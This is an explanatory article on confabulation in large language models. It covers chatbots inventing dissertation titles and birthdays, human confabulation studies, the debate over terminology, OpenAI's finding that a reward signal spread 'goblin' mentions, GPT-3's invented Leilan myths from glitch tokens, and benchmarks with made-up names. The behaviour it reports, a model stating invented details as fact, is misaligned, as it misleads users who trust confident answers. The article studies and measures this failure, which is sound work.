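# Confabulation in large language models: invented accounts of where things come from

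## What confabulation means, and three ways to ask where something came from

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, confabulates when it has no answer to give and invents one that sounds fluent and confident. The term comes from psychiatry, where confabulation means that patients with damaged memories answer questions about their lives with false stories they believe.

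In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking three popular chatbots in May 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. Kalai, the paper's first author, is a computer scientist at OpenAI, and his dissertation dates from 2001. All three chatbots gave a wrong title and a wrong year. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and placed it at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek's R1 gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007.

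Each of these titles is plausible for a machine learning thesis and came with a university and a date, so someone who asked only one of the chatbots would have had little reason to doubt its answer. Comparing all three answers would have shown that at least two were wrong.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, a syllable or a comma. The model computes, from the text so far, how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The surrounding program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A dissertation title takes perhaps a dozen rounds. Once the text includes "Boosting, Online", the likely next tokens are those that fit these words, whether or not such a thesis exists.

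Engineers call the picking "sampling", and a setting called temperature governs how much chance enters into it. The model gives each candidate token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, and the program turns the scores into probabilities by the rule

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose that at *T* = 1 three candidates have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Lowering *T* to 0.5 sharpens these to about 78, 20 and 2 per cent; raising it to 2 flattens them to about 47, 33 and 19. As *T* approaches zero the program always takes the top candidate, and the same question gets nearly the same answer every time. The answer is no truer for that. It has merely stopped varying.

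When a model picks its words partly at random, a gap in its knowledge can show up as different answers to the same question. Kalai and his co-authors asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday three times, each time telling it to respond only if it knew. The answers were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. We would expect such a spread if the model gave no date much more probability than the others.

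The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns more probability to the token that actually came next. In post-training, they turn this predictor into an assistant. They give it sample conversations to imitate, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and they use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates the model's answers and the parameters shift toward answers like those that scored well. The model retains only traces of its training text, in its parameters, and has no separate set of documents to consult. Some passages and facts leave traces strong enough for the model to reproduce them, which is called memorisation, but many leave almost none.

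The model's other source of information is the context, the text available to it during one exchange. This includes the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question and the conversation so far. With web retrieval, a search tool also adds text from the pages it fetches. None of the three chatbots searched the web for Kalai's dissertation. If they had, they might have copied the title from a page, and the answer would have been as accurate as that page.

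### The human condition behind the word

*Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a 61-year-old man, called C, who drank a bottle of whisky a day. A neighbour had found him collapsed on the pavement. He had Korsakoff syndrome, a severe loss of memory caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1) that leaves most other abilities relatively intact. His IQ was 90, compared with an estimated 101 before the illness, though he did badly on some tests of mental flexibility. After about ten weeks in hospital in central London, he told an interviewer that he had been there for two days and that he was on the Essex coast. He also said he had not seen his brother for a long time because his brother had emigrated, but his brother was visiting him every week.

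Kopelman tested C with a questionnaire, the Confabulation Battery, which includes some questions that most people should answer with "I don't know". One asked what Marilyn Monroe's father did for a living, and C said that he had been a chauffeur. No human case in this literature is closer to the dissertation titles, because the answer is short, specific and of the right type, and there is no sign that it came from a memory. Most of C's inventions, though, were about his own life, and many had once been true. For example, he claimed to have worked the year before as an aircraft technician, a job he had actually held thirty years earlier.

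Psychiatrists have long classified confabulations by what triggers them. According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a systematic review, Korsakoff first described confabulation in patients with amnesia, and in 1901 Bonhoeffer distinguished a dreamlike, spontaneous form from a "confabulation of embarrassment" that covers a gap in memory. Kopelman later revised these terms to the pair now in common use, provoked and spontaneous. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* defines provoked confabulations as responses to a direct question and spontaneous ones as arising without any external stimulus. Clinicians have linked spontaneous confabulations to frontal lobe damage. The causes remain in dispute. One hypothesis is that patients recall true events but place them at the wrong time. Another is that they try to remember, but their deficient memory produces the wrong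 thing.

The dissertation titles are provoked confabulations. Spontaneous confabulation has no exact counterpart in models, because a model writes only when given a context, though an invented reference in an essay comes fairly close if nobody asked for references.

People also invent accounts of their own actions. The best-known evidence comes from patients with severe epilepsy, rather than amnesia, whose surgeons tried to control the seizures by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020) recall in *A little history goes a long way* that such patients could respond appropriately to things they denied having seen. One of them, "Joe", drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" had appeared on his left side, and according to the review *Split-Brain*, his spoken commentary showed no insight into why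 he had drawn it.

A classic experiment from the work of Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues goes a step further by asking the patient to explain his choice. His left hemisphere, which controls speech, saw a picture of a chicken claw, and his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. He then had to choose matching cards. His right hand, controlled by the left hemisphere, chose a chicken, and his left hand, controlled by the right hemisphere, chose a shovel. When he was asked why he chose the shovel, his speaking hemisphere had no access to the snowy scene. In the version in *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, he replied, "Oh, that's simple," and explained that one needs a shovel to clean out the chicken coop. *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* reports the same explanation. Shovels are used to clean coops, but that was not why his hand chose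 one, and "I don't know" would have been a true answer.

People who have not had brain surgery also confabulate. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson published a series of small studies on healthy people. In the most famous one, presented as a consumer survey in a shop, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer asked whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

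A less famous study from the same series examined whether people can tell where a word they produce came from. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, including "ocean–moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the relevant pair raised the average frequency of the target answer (here "Tide") from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never cited one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

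No single explanation in that study can be shown to be false. If the average holds for "Tide", about half of the students who gave that answer after learning the pair would have given it anyway, and for them the mother's washing powder may be the real reason. Comparing students who had learned the pair with students who had not reveals the influence that the explanations left out.

The authors granted that some other stimulus may often have mattered more than the one they manipulated, that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that the studies do not prove people can never report such influences accurately. When asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students acknowledged an influence, but that number matched poorly with how many the cues had actually swayed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who use the stocking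 case against introspection have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reach. Whether or not the sceptics are right, people can produce a fluent reason for something they did without having observed what made them do it, and this is the finding that matters for language models.

### A working definition and its hard cases

Confabulation in language models can be defined as a fluent account, presented as fact, that fills a gap in knowledge with invented content. The term does not imply an intention to deceive. "Knowledge" here means only information that the model can draw on, from its parameters or its context, to produce the right answer. A model can instead abstain, which means declining to answer because it lacks the knowledge. Abstention differs from a refusal on safety grounds because a model that refuses may have the information.

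Hallucination is the broader and more common term. It covers any false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The dissertation titles are hallucinations as well as confabulations, but hallucination also includes errors that don't come from missing knowledge. Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The word was in the question, so the model wasn't missing any fact about the world. It miscounted, which makes the answer a hallucination but not a confabulation.

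Lies fall outside the definition because a lie doesn't require a gap in the available information. For example, a company might instruct its chatbot to conceal whose model it runs on, and the chatbot might then name the wrong developer. If the right name is in the instructions, the chatbot is covering up information it had. The definition leaves open whether a chatbot can intend anything. Lies and confabulations can look exactly alike from outside, since the difference is in what information the model had.

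Requested fiction doesn't meet a different part of the definition of confabulation, because nobody presents it as fact. If a novelist wants a thesis title for a character, "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" is a good answer. Role-play is also fiction, but it is less clearly marked. A user who asks a chatbot to play a ship's doctor knows that any stories about its years in Valparaíso are invented. But operators can write personas into system prompts that users never see, and users can stop playing without saying so. The sensible test is whether the person asking could take the answer as sincere. If the user stops playing and asks whether there really was a ship, and the chatbot makes up a name and tonnage, that answer is confabulation.

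Whether a guess counts as confabulation depends largely on its wording. "I don't know his birthday, but if you need a date, try 3 July" is an honest guess, even if the date turns out to be right. If a model that doesn't know the birthday answers only "3 July", it has filled the gap with an invention and presented it as fact. By the definition, this is confabulation even when the date is right, as a random date will be about once in 365 tries. It feels odd to use the word for a true statement, but definitions of confabulated memory can allow for this too. *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) quotes one from the philosopher Robins, which lets a confabulated memory resemble a real event as long as the resemblance is a coincidence. Counting only wrong answers therefore understates how often a model invents, because it misses the inventions that happen to be right.

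The reverse case is an error copied from a page, which is false but not invented. If a chatbot with web retrieval repeats a wrong title for Kalai's thesis from a page it found, the error is in the page, and any fix has to start there. One sentence can contain both faults, as when a model copies a wrong date from the page and makes up a university.

### The quarrel over the word

People have objected to all the usual names for these errors. "Hallucination" suggests perception, and Kalai and colleagues, who use the word in their title, note that the error differs fundamentally from the human experience. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 says in a footnote that the term may lead people to picture the model as human, but still uses it. "Confabulation" suggests a damaged memory. "Bullshit", which Hicks and colleagues proposed in 2024, suggests indifference to truth. They took the term from the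 philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished the bullshitter, who does not care how things are, from the liar, who cares about the truth enough to hide it.

The philosophers Pantsar and Fabry want to drop all three words. They treat the words as metaphors, which explain something unfamiliar through something familiar. They hold that a metaphor can fail because the two things are too unlike, because no workable mapping connects them, or because the familiar thing is itself unclear.

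They argue that "hallucination" fails in all of these ways. Researchers disagree about what human hallucinations are, but hallucinations are conscious experiences, and there is no evidence that chatbots have any such experiences. Hallucinations also occur in perception, while a chatbot's mistakes occur in producing language, which psychologists class as a form of action.

Pantsar and Fabry also argue against "confabulation", which other writers have defended. Edwards, in the technology magazine *Ars Technica* in 2023, preferred the word because he saw "a creative gap-filling principle at work". A year later, the psychologist Henriques recommended it in *Psychology Today* for false content produced without intent to deceive. Pantsar and Fabry reply that clinicians and philosophers use the term in several senses, concerning memory, language or evidence, and have never settled on one. Restricting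 it to memory would not solve the problem, they argue, because a person who confabulates a memory seems to recall an episode from a personal past, which a chatbot does not have. They add that people confabulate to make sense of themselves and of what has happened to them, usually in conversation with others, and they see no evidence that chatbots do the same.

Pantsar and Fabry follow Hicks and colleagues in dividing the claim that ChatGPT produces "bullshit" into a soft and a hard version. The soft version requires no intention to mislead, but Pantsar and Fabry think it still credits ChatGPT with activities and an agenda. The hard version does require an intention to mislead. Hicks and colleagues argue for it by pointing out that people can usefully describe the program as if it had intentions, and by appealing to what its designers built it to do. Pantsar and Fabry reply that describing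 a thing as if it had intentions does not give it any. They add that there is little evidence about the designers' purposes, and that those purposes are a separate subject from the chatbot's errors.

Pantsar and Fabry argue that the choice of word matters because some readers will take the metaphor literally and credit the machine with beliefs or feelings. They also reject the suggestion that everyday senses of the words would be good enough, because ordinary speakers disagree about such words as much as specialists do. They propose writing "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong" instead.

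Edwards had conceded much of this beforehand. He called "confabulation" similarly imperfect, and he wrote that ChatGPT does not work like the human brain. His claim was only that the word picks out the right feature, the filling of a gap. A fuller defence is available from Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, who applies terms such as "grounded" to a model's explanations according to what one can measure about them, with no claim about inner experience, and who suggests that model outputs may show a "structural analog" of confabulation. In one of his experiments a model chose settings to make compiled programs run faster. Its choices helped 72 per cent of the time, but the mechanism it gave as the reason matched the measured changes only 41 per cent of the time. By his own reckoning such figures could be off by 10 to 15 points. Even so, good results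 and plausible reasons had come apart, and it took no theory of the machine's mind to see it. (When he writes that Nisbett and Wilson showed healthy people to confabulate routinely, he claims rather more for their studies than they did.)

Pantsar and Fabry are right that the clinical picture does not carry over, and the word misleads anyone who infers from it that a chatbot has a memory like C's or believes its own stories as C did. But their replacement, "factually incorrect", loses a distinction we need when asking where something came from. It covers the miscount of Ds, the title copied from a bad page and the title made up on the spot, which call for different remedies, and it leaves out the lucky birthday, which was correct. We can avoid most of their objections by stipulating a definition that does not mention memory, belief or experience, though readers must then keep that definition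 in mind. Some technical work uses the word more narrowly still, only for wrong answers that change arbitrarily when the question is repeated.

### Historical, textual and causal origin

The question about Kalai's dissertation has one right answer, but "Where did that come from?" has at least three, depending on what the person wants to know. An origin account (any answer to that question about a name, idea, phrase or output) may be true under one reading of the question and false under another.

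OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models had increasingly begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. Suppose the model uses the word four times in a conversation about software, and the user asks where it gets the word.

The user may want to know something's historical origin, including who coined it, when and why. For "goblin", the answer is in dictionaries, which commonly derive the English word from medieval French.

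The user may instead want the word's textual origin, meaning the training documents or retrieved pages the model got it from. Fairy tales, fantasy novels and role-playing game manuals are the obvious candidates, but they are guesses without a record of the text the model was trained on or retrieved.

The causal origin of an output is the training and computation that made the model produce it in this context and this often. OpenAI looked for the causal origin of ChatGPT's goblins and found that "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose, accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. The company then examined the reward signal it had used in reinforcement learning to encourage this personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem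 without those words. During training, mentions of the creatures increased under the Nerdy instructions, and they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy personality to the model's other responses.

The model might give its puzzled user any of three replies. "English took the word from French, where it meant a mischievous spirit" may be good history, but it doesn't explain the fourth goblin. "People online use it all the time" may describe the training text accurately, but it is the wrong cause. OpenAI considered a broad internet trend and set the idea aside because a trend should have spread the goblins more evenly. "A reward signal for a playful personality favoured it" is the cause OpenAI reports, though it would be absurd as a history of the word. The split-brain patient's remark about the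 coop had the same fault as the first reply, and so did "My mother uses Tide" when it came from students whom the word pair had in fact influenced. Each statement was true, or could well have been, but didn't answer the question about causes.

The three origins sometimes overlap. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning, and it describes a loop in which text that a model writes during training becomes material for further training. Such examples belong to both the textual and the causal origin of these words in GPT-5.5, and earlier models wrote some of them. A claim can also have one origin without the others. Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" as the title of Kalai's thesis. That claim has no historical origin, and quite possibly no document makes it, but it has a causal origin, since something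 in Llama's training and computation produced those words and not others.

Causal claims can also explain behavior at different levels. The Nerdy instructions in the context help to explain why a goblin appeared in one particular conversation, and the reward explains why the model already tended to mention goblins. Neither identifies the computation inside the network that ranked "goblin" above "bug" at a particular token. The evidence for the reward is good, but all of it comes from OpenAI, which investigated its own product with records that no outsider has. Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking after the company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, which fits the explanation. But GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone found the cause, mentioned them more often again, even though it never had that personality. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature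 words out of its training data. It gives no figures for an otherwise identical model trained from the start without that reward, which would provide the same comparison as Nisbett and Wilson's students who never saw "ocean–moon".

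## Invented myths: GPT-3 on the names petertodd and Leilan

In early 2023, GPT-3, the family of OpenAI language models that came before ChatGPT, gave many accounts of Leilan, describing her as a moon goddess, a Mesopotamian mother goddess and the patron of Uruk, an ancient city in what is now Iraq. No traditional mythology has a goddess of that name. People later traced the name to a character in *Puzzle & Dragons*, a Japanese mobile game, so we can compare the myths with its real source.

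In January 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were sorting the vocabulary of GPT models into clusters when they noticed that the same odd strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", kept turning up. GPT-3 models behaved strangely when a prompt contained one of these strings. When asked to repeat it, a model might give a different word, an evasion or an insult. Researchers now call these strings glitch tokens. They are so rare in a model's training text that the model hardly learned what they stand for. Watkins went on to study one of them, petertodd, which led him to Leilan. He published his findings in April 2023 in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (Watkins, 2023).

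He worked mainly with three models. The base model, davinci, had only been pretrained. OpenAI had tuned davinci-instruct-beta to follow instructions, and had trained text-davinci-003 further on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI withdrew all its GPT-3 models in January 2024, so outsiders can no longer repeat the experiments.

The token petertodd, which begins with a space, matches the username of Peter K. Todd, a Bitcoin developer. The models wrote some very unpleasant things in response to the token, but these outputs are not evidence about him. Below, "petertodd" always means the token.

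### In the vocabulary but hardly in the training text

Developers set a model's vocabulary before training it, usually by byte-pair encoding. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this method learns an ordered list of merges from a body of text. In the standard version, a program starts with single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours, joins them into a new unit and repeats. "t" and "h" merge early, and "th" and "e" soon after. A rare name becomes a single token only if it appears extremely often in the text.

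On the Reddit forum r/counting, people take turns posting the next whole number. One of them, davidjl123, had made 163,477 posts there, according to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. The string " davidjl" became token number 23282. SolidGoldMagikarp was another of the forum's counters.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, note that developers typically build a model's vocabulary separately from training the model, using a smaller dataset. If they then leave the repetitive pages out of the model's training data, the token stays in the vocabulary, but the model has little or no text from which to learn its meaning. Land and Bartolo call such tokens "under-trained" and reserve "untrained" for cases with clear signs that a token never occurred in the training data.

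A token can also become rare because the tokenizer uses longer tokens that contain it. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* gives the example of "practition", which almost never appears by itself because "practitioner" and "practitioners" have their own tokens.

A model represents each token in its input with a list of numbers, called an embedding, that starts out random. In many models, training adjusts a token's embedding only when the token occurs in the text, so the embedding of a very rare token carries little information. The model receives " Leilan" as one item, not as a series of letters, so it can connect the token with a girl's name only through what it has learned about the token's spelling or the words that usually appear near it. Models do learn a fair amount about spelling. The other words in the prompt work as usual, so a model asked for a poem about a token that carries almost no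 information can still write one.

### What the models wrote

Watkins prompted text-davinci-003 with the start of a conversation in which a user asks a friendly AI assistant for a poem about petertodd. The assistant's reply breaks off after "Sure, here is a poem about", so the model had to supply both the subject and the poem. Watkins ran this prompt 2,000 times at a temperature of 0.7. Leilan appeared in 1,042 of the poems (52 per cent), Pyrrha in 488, Skydragon in 485 and Tsukuyomi in 168. Only 12 poems (0.6 per cent, which Watkins misprints as 6 per cent) named petertodd. The four larger counts add up to more than 2,000, so some poems must have named more than one figure. One of his examples is introduced as a poem about Skydragon but then praises the power of Leilan.

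The 52 per cent figure comes from one wording of the request. Late in 2023 Watkins tried 4,608 variants, asking for psalms, warnings, jokes and so on, and recorded the model's five most likely next tokens each time. Skydragon and Leilan each had an average share of about 0.22, and Pyrrha had 0.11. Requests for psalms tended to produce Leilan, and requests for warnings tended to produce Ultron, a robot villain from Marvel comics.

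A poem written on request is fiction, so its contents don't count as confabulation. But the models stated their inventions as fact when Watkins gave them the opening "Leilan is the archetype of" and had each one complete it 500 times. He then counted how many answers mentioned each theme.

| Theme | davinci | davinci-instruct-beta | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goddess | 43% | 67% | 93% |
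| Motherhood | 32% | 58% | 66% |
| Fertility | 8% | 16% | 87% |
| Mesopotamia | 6% | 1% | 87% |
| War | 15% | 6% | 26% |
| Love | 5% | 6% | 15% |
| Moon | 3% | 10% | 8% |

All three models favoured a goddess, but only text-davinci-003 regularly placed her in Mesopotamia. The moon hardly features in these answers and appears mostly in the poems. When Watkins asked the two tuned models for 250 poems each about Leilan, they made her a goddess of the moon, beauty and love. The prompt influenced the result here too, since the word "archetype" strongly suggests mythology.

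Some answers were specific enough to check. At temperature zero, text-davinci-003 called Leilan the patron goddess of Uruk, who was actually Inanna, also called Ishtar. Other answers made her the patron of Tyre, whose patron was the god Melqart. When asked for a tale about petertodd, text-davinci-003 often told one about Leilan instead, and about a fifth of these tales described Leilan as a brave and noble man. Asked "Who is Leilan", davinci-instruct-beta once produced an interview in which the character's creator explained her. The creator was invented, but the answer was right that Leilan came from a work of fiction.

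The associations for petertodd were darker. Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta 250 times which character from the Bible was closest to the token, and Satan came first with 75 answers. Iago led among Shakespeare's characters with 78, and Sauron led for *The Lord of the Rings*, also with 78. The answers from text-davinci-003 were much milder: the priest Melchizedek, Prospero and, for *Star Wars*, the robot C-3PO. When completing the "archetype" sentence at temperature zero, the base model described petertodd as an anti-hero and text-davinci-003 described it as a hero. One of the stray outputs that Watkins collected is a full origin story, in which petertodd is "a hyper-intelligent alien parasite that crash-landed on Earth in the 1500s".

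### Where the names came from

Watkins traced the name Leilan to *Puzzle & Dragons*, a game in which players collect gods and monsters and pit them against each other. Skydragon and Tsukuyomi come from the same game, although Tsukuyomi is also a moon deity in Japanese mythology. He at first traced Pyrrha to the game as well but later corrected himself. That token more likely comes from Pyrrha Nikos, a warrior in the animated series *RWBY*.

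A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist then examined the public part of the text used to build the vocabulary, about a fifth of the total, and found mangled text dumps connected with the game. The dumps seem to have put some very obscure tokens into GPT-3's vocabulary. Three of its Japanese tokens are nested pieces of the word for "thirty-one", and a player traced them to a dungeon in the game that advertised Baskin-Robbins, the ice cream chain with 31 flavours.

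The token petertodd matches the developer's username on Reddit and the code-sharing site GitHub, as well as his web address, and the models' answers often turned to cryptocurrency. The match is convincing, but *Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J* acknowledges that it remains unclear why the username became a token.

The game dumps explain how Leilan got into the vocabulary, but they don't show which documents about her, if any, GPT-3 learned from. The model had its own training text, which OpenAI has not released, so where its statements about her came from is mostly guesswork.

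### What the models may have been working from

The simplest explanation, that GPT-3 had no information about Leilan and made up something to suit the request, accounts for only some of the results. Watkins found in casual tests that text-davinci-003 would write bland verse about any made-up name, praising courage if the name sounded male and beauty if it sounded female. Inventing a goddess is not much different. But this doesn't explain why one model placed Leilan in Mesopotamia 87 per cent of the time, or why a request about petertodd would bring up Leilan when nothing in the sound of either name suggests the other.

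Leakage between tokens could explain the switch, since a model can't easily distinguish two tokens if training leaves them with nearly the same embedding. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins report that they first noticed the glitch tokens because their embeddings lay close to the average of all 50,257 in the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share. They measured this in GPT-2 and in GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary. OpenAI never released GPT-3's embeddings, so nobody outside the company could check whether petertodd and Leilan were close together in that model. If the cause were simple confusion, tokens should also switch in both directions. Petertodd turned into many other glitch tokens, but Watkins saw none turn into petertodd until July 2023, when he found a single example.

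There is also a reason to doubt that the model had never seen Leilan. In training, the slope of the error with respect to a candidate token's raw score *z*ᵢ is

∂*L*/∂*z*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ,

where *L* is the error, *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave the token, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the token really came next and 0 if it did not. Training moves scores against the slope. For a token that never comes next, the slope is always positive, so training only ever pushes its score down. Yet in some of Watkins's prompts, Leilan took 90 per cent of the weight among the five likeliest tokens. An odd input like petertodd can produce odd scores, so this isn't proof, but it suggests that GPT-3 had met the name before.

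GPT-3's training data may have contained enough about Leilan to give the model a faint impression of her. In the game, she is a winged woman with flaming swords who fights alongside gods. In two fan stories from 2015, she battles Satan together with Tsukuyomi and the angel Metatron. She and three of her siblings represent the four animals of the Chinese constellations, and she is the red bird. A player pointed out this basis in traditional mythology, which Watkins had thought she lacked. GPT-3 was therefore roughly right when it called her a goddess. It was wrong to link her with the moon, because her element is fire, but the link could have come from the moon god Tsukuyomi, whose name would often have appeared near hers.

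Watkins also suggests a source for the references to Mesopotamia. Tell Leilan is an archaeological site in Syria, and texts about it would contain the same token close to the names of ancient deities. This fits text-davinci-003's answers well. It explains the references to the moon less well than Watkins supposes, because he calls Ishtar a lunar goddess, but Mesopotamians linked her with the planet Venus.

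Older models had learned something from the game *Puzzle & Dragons*. According to *glitch token catalog almost a full clear*, which traces glitch tokens to their sources, GPT-2 mostly produced material from the game when given a Japanese token on its own. Sample text in *An examination of GPT-2′s boring yet effective glitch* includes "Dragon Caller", a term from the game. The *duality* experiment with GPT-2 and GPT-J also found a maternal or divine Leilan and a powerful male petertodd, but its evidence is weak because its prompts called both names archetypes, some prompts presented the two as a pair, and chatbots did the analysis.

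The strange behaviour seems to have begun before post-training. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* reports that base models and the instruction-following models made from them reacted to the same tokens in similar ways. Post-training did change what the models wrote, for example by turning petertodd from an anti-hero into a hero.

The best explanation for the Leilan myth is probably that GPT-3 had a faint and partly correct association between the name and gods and battles, perhaps mixed with the site in Syria, and the wording of the prompt led the model to expand this into a myth with cities and titles. Nobody established whether GPT-3 could reproduce any passage about her, which would have been evidence of memorisation. The switch from petertodd to Leilan remains unexplained.

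### Controls and selection

Watkins compared petertodd with two controls, "petertogg", a made-up near-copy, and " gmaxwell", a glitch token that matches the username of Gregory Maxwell, another Bitcoin developer. He asked text-davinci-003 what you get if you allow each of them to steer human civilisation. Almost 60 per cent of the answers for petertodd mentioned AI or computer algorithms, and almost 25 per cent mentioned Ultron. For each control, about 4 per cent mentioned AI and none mentioned Ultron. When he asked what you get by crossing each string with language, AI came up in about 35 per cent of answers for petertodd, 4 per cent for petertogg and 6 per cent for gmaxwell.

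So the prompt alone didn't produce the AI theme, and neither a similar spelling nor a glitch token from the same part of the internet was enough to produce it. But these controls test only the AI theme, and Watkins gives no comparable counts for the goddess, such as 500 answers about a made-up woman's name and 500 about another character from the game. Without them, we can't say how much of the 93 per cent is due to Leilan and how much to the word "archetype".

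Watkins published his prompts and usually 250 or more outputs for each, so readers could check most of his percentages. But he chose the quotations because they were striking, and he sometimes built new prompts from the strangest lines of earlier outputs. One such prompt already described petertodd as "a self-modifying loop", and its continuations were among the most sinister he collected. He also tried many wordings on a whim, and we don't know how many dull ones he dropped. Later he wrote that he had hoped the dark material would help the case for slowing down AI development, and he left open whether he was seeing patterns that weren't there.

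### Later work and current models

Other researchers soon replaced the manual search with automated methods. Land and Bartolo built tools for finding under-trained tokens and applied these tools to a wide range of models with public parameters. Li and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, analysed 7,895 glitch tokens from seven language models and three commercial ones, and built a detector that looks for clusters among the embeddings.

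In 2026, Tang and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open models. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and labelled the token a glitch if the model failed any of these tasks. Between 11.9 and 19.5 per cent of each vocabulary failed. A failure doesn't necessarily mean the model had barely seen the token, because between 15 and 29 per cent of the failures were in counting alone, which models also get wrong with familiar words.

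Tang and colleagues also report a smaller, more recent case similar to the Leilan myth. When a prompt contained "fort awesome", a model correctly described a library of icons for websites. When it contained "fortawesome", which is a single glitch token, the model described a game about building forts. Tang and colleagues then replaced the glitch token with a sequence of better-learned tokens that spell the same letters, and the model described the icon library again. Across five models, such replacements raised accuracy on questions about things whose names contain glitch tokens from 43.7 to 69.3 per cent. The model and the text of the question stayed the same, so the division into tokens must have caused many of the wrong answers, even though the models had the knowledge to answer correctly.

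Something similar probably happened to ChatGPT on 14 February 2023, when it stopped mishandling the old glitch tokens. Watkins first thought that OpenAI had patched it, but later thought it more likely that the company had switched to a model with a new vocabulary. The string petertodd now probably reached the model as "pet", "erto" and "dd", and ChatGPT wrote bad verse in praise of a Bitcoin developer. GPT-4 also has a different vocabulary and doesn't show the petertodd effect, although Willison reports that it misread " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL".

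Outsiders can't run the full tests for glitch tokens on today's leading models, so it is harder to establish whether those models have them. Tang and colleagues say the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they cite only forum posts and a bug report. Asking a current chatbot about the old names is no longer much of a test. Braun (2025) notes that chatbots now explain what SolidGoldMagikarp was, and they may well have learned the explanation from the many pages people have since written about it.

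## Invented biographies and word histories

GPT-3's training data may have included something about Leilan, so her myth is poor evidence of what a model does when it has no information. Researchers can get closer to that case by inventing the subject. If no bookshop in Hong Kong is called Storyhouse, no document describes it, and any specific detail a model gives about its shelves or owner is invented.

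Asking about a made-up subject also makes the right answer clear, because the model should always abstain or say that it knows of no such thing. If the subject is real but obscure, the model should abstain only if it lacks the fact. "Who played flute on 'Living in the Material World'?" has an answer, and a model that learned it in training has failed if it declines to give it. A useless program that declined every question would get a perfect score on invented names, so that score means little without another on real subjects.

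### Tests with invented names

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, measured both in thirteen models. They made 8,000 names for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica", by mixing words from real names, and checked each one against a database to make sure it wasn't already in use. For businesses, events and products, they had language models suggest names and used a search engine to check that they were new. This produced 1,950 more names, including Storyhouse and JetPrintIMIO, a printer brand.

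The requests were worded like ordinary questions, such as "Can you describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand?", with no hint of a trick. A separate language model then classified each answer by whether it treated the thing as real, and its labels matched human judgments about 95 per cent of the time.

For real subjects, Bang and colleagues generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages, assuming that most developers train their models on Wikipedia. They wanted to test what the models had learned in training, so the models answered without web search. The table gives results for six of the thirteen models, in per cent.

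| Model | Treated invented species and medicines as real | Treated invented businesses, events and products as real | Declined questions about real subjects | Wrong when it did answer them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 11.5 | 2.3 | 56.8 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 6.6 | 83.1 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.9 | 14.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5 | 13.4 | 56.7 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 18.7 | 4.1 | 45.2 |
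| Mistral Nemo | 90.9 | 76.1 | 1.1 | 75.5 |

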